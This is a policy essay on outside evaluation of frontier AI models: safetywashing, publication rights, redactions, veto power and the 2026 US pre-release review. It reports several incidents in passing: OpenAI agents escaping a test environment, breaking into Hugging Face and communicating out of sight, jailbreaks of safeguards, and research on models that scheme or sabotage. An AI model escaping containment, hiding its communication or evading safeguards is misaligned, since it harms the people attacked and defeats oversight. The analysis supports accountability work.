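Articles for business customers use evaluations both to warn and to reassure. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* urged managers to read about METR's findings before building anything on the model. IT Brief UK, which is aimed at corporate technology buyers, relayed OpenAI's statement that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before.

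Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, called the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 the "credibility anchor" for a claim about OpenAI's launch. It quoted the finding that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the institute had tested on hacking tasks. That finding is evidence of capability and, if anything, a reason for caution. The institute had also broken the model's safeguards. These articles show what customers may read, but not what they decided to buy.

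Developers have used government testing to argue against state laws. In August 2024, while California's legislature was passing an AI safety bill, Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement with the US institute and wrote that it was important that such testing happen at the national level. A year later, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such an agreement would then have substituted for legal duties, even though the public had not seen its terms.

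It is harder to find legislators who cite an institute's tests as a reason not to regulate. There is a clearer example of the opposite, in which the expectation of testing gave legislators grounds for complaint. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company told *Time* that it had given the UK institute the model only after release.

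### Who should have to prove what?

The strongest critique of evaluators applies even when they are quoted accurately. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community*, a forum post also known as "Why AI evaluation regimes are bad", an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The adviser considers this disagreement reason enough to stop until developers can prove that their work is safe. Evaluators instead accept that a company may proceed unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though they admit that their tests cannot show that a model is safe.

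The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. In the earlier example, the risk was 20 per cent before testing, about 5 per cent after a clean result and 67 per cent after a flag. Suppose one country permits a release only if the developer shows the risk is below 10 per cent, and another forbids it only if somebody shows the risk is above 50 per cent. Both would allow the model with the clean result and stop the flagged one. If the test produces no usable result, the risk stays at 20 per cent, so the first country stops the release and the second allows it.

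GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this case. OpenAI released the model even though METR could not obtain a reliable measurement. Anthropic likewise released Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. If developers had to prove safety, the companies would have had to resolve these missing results before launch, but in practice they became caveats.

People who replied to the post objected that evaluators did not create this situation. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so campaigners already had to persuade legislators that AI was dangerous. One commenter compared AI with medicines, which American companies could sell without proof of safety until 1938 and without proof of effectiveness until 1962. Congress added each requirement after a drug disaster. This history supports the objection, but it also suggests that disasters did more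 than testing expertise to change the law.

The critique is therefore unfair about who put the burden on the public, but it is more convincing as a warning that evaluators can make the arrangement look settled. A person who hears that experts test every major model may not realise that an inconclusive test has no consequences.

### The charge of safetywashing

Safetywashing means using safety work, or the appearance of it, to make a company or product seem safer than the evidence justifies. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Some researchers use it more narrowly, for presenting ordinary improvements in a model's capabilities as progress on safety. The broader sense covers false reassurance whether a company creates it deliberately or through careless wording.

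By that definition, the phrase about external testing of Mythos 5.1 and the introduction to the GPT-5.6 system card come close to safetywashing. Anthropic's publication of Apollo's advice is strong evidence that not every mention of an evaluator is safetywashing, because a company interested only in appearances would have left the advice out.

Leicht complicates the charge in *The AI Eval Political Economy* by pointing out that alarming results can be good publicity. A finding that a model schemes or hacks well is also evidence to investors and customers that the model is powerful. A developer may therefore publish such a finding partly because it makes the model look capable, so candour is a less reliable sign of good faith than it appears.

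Leicht worries more that people will get used to ignoring evaluations. If alarming results keep accompanying releases and nothing terrible follows, opponents of regulation can cite those releases as proof that the evaluators were wrong, even if the evaluators only meant to show where the technology was heading. Leicht argues that evaluators who think a current model is seriously dangerous should object to its release, and that those who don't should stop others from presenting their results as an emergency. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 met that standard. In its report on Sol, METR partly met it by stating that the current model was not capable of fully automated research and explaining what might worry METR about later models.

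### What evaluators add

Supporters of evaluation say that laws depend on people who can test models and on evidence from those tests. Several laws now give evaluators some role. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models generally expects developers to involve outside evaluators, and California requires large developers to disclose how much they involved them. The ControlAI adviser's claim that no regulation demands external audits was therefore too sweeping. But California does not require companies to act on evaluators' findings, so its law may encourage developers to mention evaluators without making the findings matter more.

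Some of the evidence would not otherwise reach outsiders. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) based its assessment of how AI agents misbehave partly on incidents that companies had reported privately to METR. The findings on GPT-5.6 could also help legislators by showing that a leading evaluator could not measure a leading model and that the UK institute expected to find more ways around the model's safeguards. Both findings support the case for regulation more than the case against it.

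Another defence is that evaluators publish caveats, which will expose a developer who exaggerates. Caveats limited misuse of METR's report on Sol, since journalists and even a vendor's blog repeated METR's doubts. They worked less well where the developer controlled the summary. OpenAI left out METR's warning about oversight, and its introduction left out the UK institute's jailbreaks. Readers can easily discover both omissions, but only if they read two long documents.

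The strongest defence of these evaluations is that without them, the public would have only the developer's word. The GPT-5.6 rows support this well. OpenAI had every reason to publicise its automated testing, which used 700,000 hours of computer chip time, and less reason to look for an outsider who could break the result within hours. The defence is weaker for Mythos 5.1, because METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic. Even then, an evaluator can tell readers what a claim is based on, as METR did with the survey of 16 employees.

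This defence compares evaluation with doing nothing. The ControlAI adviser would rather spend the money on informing legislators about extinction risk and campaigning for a ban, and the table cannot show whether that or evaluation would reduce the danger more. One commenter added that telling people today's model cannot cause a catastrophe, even if true, may make them complacent about next year's model.

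### If evaluations reassure people, why is trust so low?

Outside testing expanded between 2024 and the summer of 2026, though Kelly and others reported setbacks to British access that September. If outside testing had a strong legitimising effect, we might expect the public to trust AI companies. A Pew survey published in April 2025 found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (September 2026) described deep distrust of the industry among investors, business leaders and government officials, though this was reporting, not a poll.

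The distrust extended to evaluators. Olson reports that Anthropic had suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator for the industry, and that sceptics objected to financial and personal ties between the two organisations. An evaluator that people distrust can do little to reassure them, as the earlier experiment on seals suggested.

Testing may have increased trust even though trust remains low. Olson was writing just after a series of hacking incidents involving AI, and trust might have been even lower without any outside examination. Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. That rise doesn't show that testing worked, because the question was about businesses in general and many people had started using chatbots in the meantime. Most of them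 had probably never heard of METR or the institutes.

Legislators and large customers may also be a better audience to measure than the public. They matter more to a developer, are more likely than most people to know that an evaluation took place, and have reasons to want one they can cite. Olson reports that several figures with Washington ties were considering starting evaluation organisations, which suggests that they expect an evaluator's judgement to influence somebody.

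## Who decides what a company's outside evaluator may publish?

An organisation can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer invites it. The developer also decides which systems and employees the evaluator may see, sometimes pays for the work, and usually sets the confidentiality terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more freedom to publish, and negotiated the limits of that freedom with them over the following weeks.

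### How private evaluators get work

A publicly traded company also picks and pays its auditor, but the law requires it to have one and restricts the auditor's other ties to the company. AI developers face few such rules, so they can stop inviting an evaluator they find troublesome.

Some evaluators work for a fee, as Apollo Research did when Anthropic hired it to test Claude Opus 4. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for its assessments, though it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers to process.

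Refusing a fee removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs access to do this work. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the commenter's account, kept quiet about fraud at Enron because it could not afford to lose the client. Shlegeris shared the worry but replied that Redwood, which also studies AI risks, mostly avoids the problem because it could keep working without official relationships with developers.

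Evaluators have gradually won better publication terms. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and later wrote that it had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 had redactions, but Lucas Sato of METR could list them: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

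### The promises of September 2026

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to admitting them at once. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that he also wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

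Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to stand aside. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

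On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and look for signs of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and it conceded in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

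Anthropic later wrote that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Accenture may well pass that test, since a fee from Anthropic would be a small part of its income. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it would have a commercial reason to want AI to look trustworthy even if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

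The same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter with conditions for embedded evaluation. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports what they asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors have
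- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish the results
- protection from coercion and retaliation
- evaluators who are independent, transparent and scientifically objective
- several evaluators in each company, with different specialities and points of view

Some members of the coalition could expect to do this work, so they had an interest in good terms. But most of the conditions would protect any evaluator, including METR's competitors.

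### What the companies asked for in private

On 13 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings might reveal trade secrets, and that embedded staff might take them to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

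Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, however, Anthropic kept a right to review and approve reports until they had become familiar with its models. OpenAI replied that it had no wish to sign off entire reports and usually removed confidential details. Evaluators, it added, could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

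It is reasonable for a company to check a new evaluator's draft, because someone unfamiliar with a model can misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But the company could catch mistakes with a right to comment and protect secrets with a right to redact. A right to sign off also lets it hold back a report that is accurate and harmless but embarrassing. Such a right is hard to reconcile with the promise Amodei made a month earlier. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, then the evaluator it pays is also among those with the least freedom to publish.

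Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators may publish confidential details without the company's consent, and that some developers already use it. If this is right, some companies have accepted more generous terms than either Anthropic or OpenAI described.

The talks with METR ended in a compromise. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In METR's first large report, published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This arrangement left METR in control of its conclusions but let Anthropic decide how much of the evidence readers saw. The terms that OpenAI's embedded evaluators and Anthropic's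 newer ones have obtained are less clear.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had begun that work a month before Amodei's essay. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

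*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it had to trust the company's records. A 2025 review had also relied on Anthropic's good faith, and METR acknowledged afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

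Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Much of the public evidence for this comes from a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that the Anthropic-only scores understated the company's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

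METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

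The public calculations range from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling. Part of METR's basis for settling on about a doubling was redacted, along with most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

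Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Many people will not have read that warning. The summary line of AP's story (2026) put the pace at around twice that of a year earlier, without giving a range.

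### A disagreement over a factor of two

METR also reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

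The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below two. METR's own benchmark estimate could have been off by several tenths in either direction.

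Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that METR had been right about July. The timing alone does not show that METR prompted the change.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can contradict its host in public. METR (2026) had already done so in May, when it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later.

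The two November documents differ, however, in how much they could have hurt Anthropic. Amodei had been warning about AI-accelerated research himself, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled, so Anthropic lost little by letting METR publish that estimate. The criticism of the risk report was less welcome, because it suggested that the public had read a more reassuring version than the company's own staff had. METR could make that criticism only because it had seen both versions.

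### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had given outside researchers much less time to investigate a more embarrassing incident. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood then investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation, and the table compares them with those of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

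| | OpenAI's July incidents | AI-accelerated research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Staff | Three researchers | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed in advance | METR chose its methods, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| Use of the main models concerned | Not allowed | Not requested |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |

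The first column adds up to about 18 working days and the second to nearly 140. A short investigation produces findings sooner, and METR published its own on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But nobody else outside the company investigated, so only OpenAI could disclose what the three researchers did not see.

In a letter to Sam Altman dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had restricted the audit. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. The question was fair, although the episode also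 suited his argument for a bill he is promoting, which would make such audits compulsory.

A month later, OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators may disclose large cuts, which answers only part of this complaint. The statement covers what a company removes from a finished report. Blumenthal was asking about data that the investigators may never have received, which an evaluator could not flag without knowing it existed.

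### What secrecy protects

Developers do have secrets worth protecting. A report might include details that could help an attacker, or describe a new training method and save a competitor months of work. McCandlish also argues that anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should not want a safety report to speed up other developers. This argument is convenient for Anthropic but could still be right.

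The information a company wants to keep secret is often also the evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The overlap must have been especially large at Anthropic, since a record of which techniques had sped up research would be both evidence of acceleration and something close to instructions for achieving it.

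Fear of leaks by evaluators' staff is easier to deal with. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. The measures that Reuters described would have greater drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. A ban on evaluators working at two companies at once would also make it harder to compare companies, as METR did in its study of four developers, and there are few qualified evaluators to divide among them.

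A company could also keep its model's internal workings private by giving evaluators more queries and computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested this with small neural networks trained to carry out audits. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Most of the audited models were tiny, so the results may not carry over to Claude or GPT, but they suggest that an evaluator needs deeper access when it has reason to distrust the company.

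Some researchers object to relying on confidential evidence at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how humans could lose control of AI is too new for anyone to "audit" a company in the usual sense. An accountant can check figures against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. If experts see only each other's verdicts, they cannot debate the evidence and work out what the standards should be.

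When a company withholds information, the evaluator also has to decide what to assume about it. Buck Shlegeris points out that if evaluators make their best guess, a company with bad results gains by hiding them. If they assume the worst, they may be unfair and lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then took the site less seriously.

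Evaluators can partly make up for redactions by marking every important one and describing what kind of information is missing, as METR did in November. They can also state whether the missing material affects their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can then treat the published argument as complete. Readers learned from the equivalent statement about Anthropic's research that the argument was badly incomplete, which is useful to know but does not help them check it. Evaluators can do the same for a company's own documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text and described what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

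Another possibility is to send the full report to a public body in confidence. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has proposed tiered disclosure, in which companies share more with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries than with the public. Officials could see whether a redaction protected a trade secret or merely spared the company embarrassment. They could also compare reports from several developers, which an evaluator confined to one company could not. In the United States the obvious recipient would be the government's AI institute, but it has gone quiet about its evaluations of American models, so the public might learn no more than it does now.

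## Would a power to block releases solve the problem?

A government office that read METR's unredacted reports could judge a release better than the public can, but without a veto it could do little about a bad one. Many critics of voluntary testing therefore want a public body that can block releases. At least one developer agrees in principle. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company wrote this on the day the government forced it to withdraw two models through a process that it thought had none of those qualities.

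### What a veto would change

If a reviewer can block a release, the fact that a model is on sale is some evidence that it passed review, as calculated earlier. People who will never read an evaluation could rely on that evidence.

The reviewer would also have to answer for its decision. If a model that METR examined later causes harm, METR can fairly reply that it only gave an opinion. An agency that had licensed the model would have to explain its decision to legislators, and perhaps to a judge. The agency could also hold back a model after an inconclusive test, such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

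*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes such a system, which it calls approval regulation. A developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before the government let it release a model, as with the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher think US courts would probably accept such a system, but only if Congress passed a law to create it, and they worry that an agency's procedures might be too slow for AI. The idea has had some support in the White House, where Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

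### When a weak veto is worse than none

The counter-argument is that people trust an approval more when the reviewer could have refused. If the reviewer is incompetent, or has come to serve the industry it supervises, a veto makes people more likely to trust its mistaken approvals.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models were unsafe, and a reviewer with a veto caught 80 per cent of them. Suppose the public believes that figure, but the reviewer really catches only 30 per cent. Then 140 unsafe models are released, and the chance that a released model is unsafe is about 16 per cent, while the public thinks it is 5 per cent. Without a veto, all 200 would have been released. If harm rises in proportion to use, the weak veto does more harm than no veto only if misplaced trust makes people use the unsafe models at least 43 per cent more (200 divided by 140 is 1.43). If the reviewer never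 refuses anything, any extra use of the unsafe models increases the total harm.

An increase of that size is possible. A hospital might stop having a doctor check a model's advice once the government had approved the model, and legislators might see no need for other safeguards. But nobody seems to have measured such an increase for AI, so the argument is a reason to be wary of bad reviewers, not a general case against vetoes.

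A reviewer with the power to block releases may also block too many, because officials get more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful. Anthropic argued that if the government applied its June standard to every developer, new releases would more or less stop.

### The regulator that certified the 737 MAX

Unlike AI evaluators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can block a release. Airlines cannot put a new type of airliner into service in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

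The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to do this work.

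A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the plane's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff did not fully understand what the software did. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far the software could move the plane's horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but had not updated key documents. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees checking its work for the FAA.

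The House transportation committee's staff published the harshest account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The staff also found that, on other safety questions, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

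The FAA's power to ground the 737 MAX was little use while its officials were unwilling to use it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

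Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system was sound, though it could be improved, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Boeing's engineers knew the plane best. AI developers likewise know their models best, so evaluators rely on them and would still do so with a veto.

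The MAX is good evidence that an approval can mislead experts. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certificate, and Europe's later insisted on its own review before letting the plane return. But the FAA could also use its veto to keep the MAX on the ground for 20 months and allow it back only after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, which no adviser could have imposed. People also remember the MAX because the system failed. Major US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one passenger, so most of the trust in certified airliners was probably deserved.

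### How Washington came to block a release

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and security, on 2 June 2026. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft, which asked developers for 90 days of access to new models, over fears that it would slow American companies down. The final order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised compulsory licensing or clearance.

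Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for documents.

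The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. It said the model had identified some software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them, and that all eight other models it tested could do the same demonstration. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

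The UK institute had also been testing Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the institute's claim of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, but it was not clear that this had influenced the US government.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the administration had requested. Sam Altman announced it as "Bad news". The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone about a week later.

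The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and briefed staff from the leading companies at the White House. According to Techdirt, Axios reported that the administration would not publish the text and that the framework would exclude open models, which anyone can download. An official told reporters, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

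Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It then refused to release the key documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement.

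Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal, dated 30 October. The government withheld all 60 pages it found, including the seven-page framework. The exemptions it claimed for the framework include one for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

### Is this licensing?

Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that developers need the government's consent to release a model although no statute requires it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, used a similar phrase in June, after OpenAI's experience suggested that Anthropic was not a special case. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created such a system but that the steps together amount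 to one. Adam Conner, who wrote that piece, also used the term in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The administration disputes this. It can point to the disclaimer in the June order and to its statement that GPT-5.6 needed no formal permission. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), who writes about government contracts, thinks the argument over "voluntary" and "mandatory" review misses the pressure that will come from government purchasing. The leading developers all want to sell to the government, so agencies can prefer suppliers who have been through the review, and later require it, without a licensing law.

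The critics are right that a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would hesitate to refuse a request. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, a formal decision and a way to appeal, and this arrangement has none that the public can see. Its legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of the models as an export of technology, even though users never see a model's code or weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The theory also covers only foreigners, so it might not have kept Fable 5 from Americans if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Developers therefore cannot be sure whether the government would try this again, or whether it could do so lawfully.

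### Can a secret clearance justify confidence?

That depends partly on the evaluation behind it. The table shows what is publicly known about each decision.

| Decision | Known basis | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon's report | Conflicting descriptions of the report |
| End of the controls, 30 June | A new filter, and the US institute's tests of the old and new safeguards | Anthropic's account |
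| Full release of GPT-5.6, July | 12 days of testing and meetings with OpenAI | No government findings |
| Reviews under the August framework | The NSA's classified test of hacking ability | Neither the framework nor the threshold |

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the first decision came before the classified testing process could have existed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". That may be too strong, since a real report prompted the decision, but nobody had announced in advance what kind of flaw would lead to a withdrawal.

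The second decision reveals the most. Anthropic announced that the new filter blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, and that government researchers agreed its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government had withdrawn the model. If Anthropic was exaggerating, the institute was in the best position to correct it. But officials had reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Budd's office (2026) was asking the White House about this four days before Anthropic's announcement.

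The events of June showed that the government would act on a result it disliked, which gives people one reason to take a clearance seriously. But the public does not know how good the tests are, or whether the decisions depend on them. The Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February, and a federal judge had found one of the department's measures against the company unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June order. If officials did favour friendly companies, a release would be better evidence of good relations with the White House than of safety.

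A clearance also covers less than people may assume. The order's test concerns hacking, so a model could pass it and still deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. Tillipman adds that the NSA's designation is a warning about a model's abilities, not a seal of approval, but expects companies to present the process as a credential. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* similarly argues that voluntary review lets large developers "borrow the legitimacy of the state".

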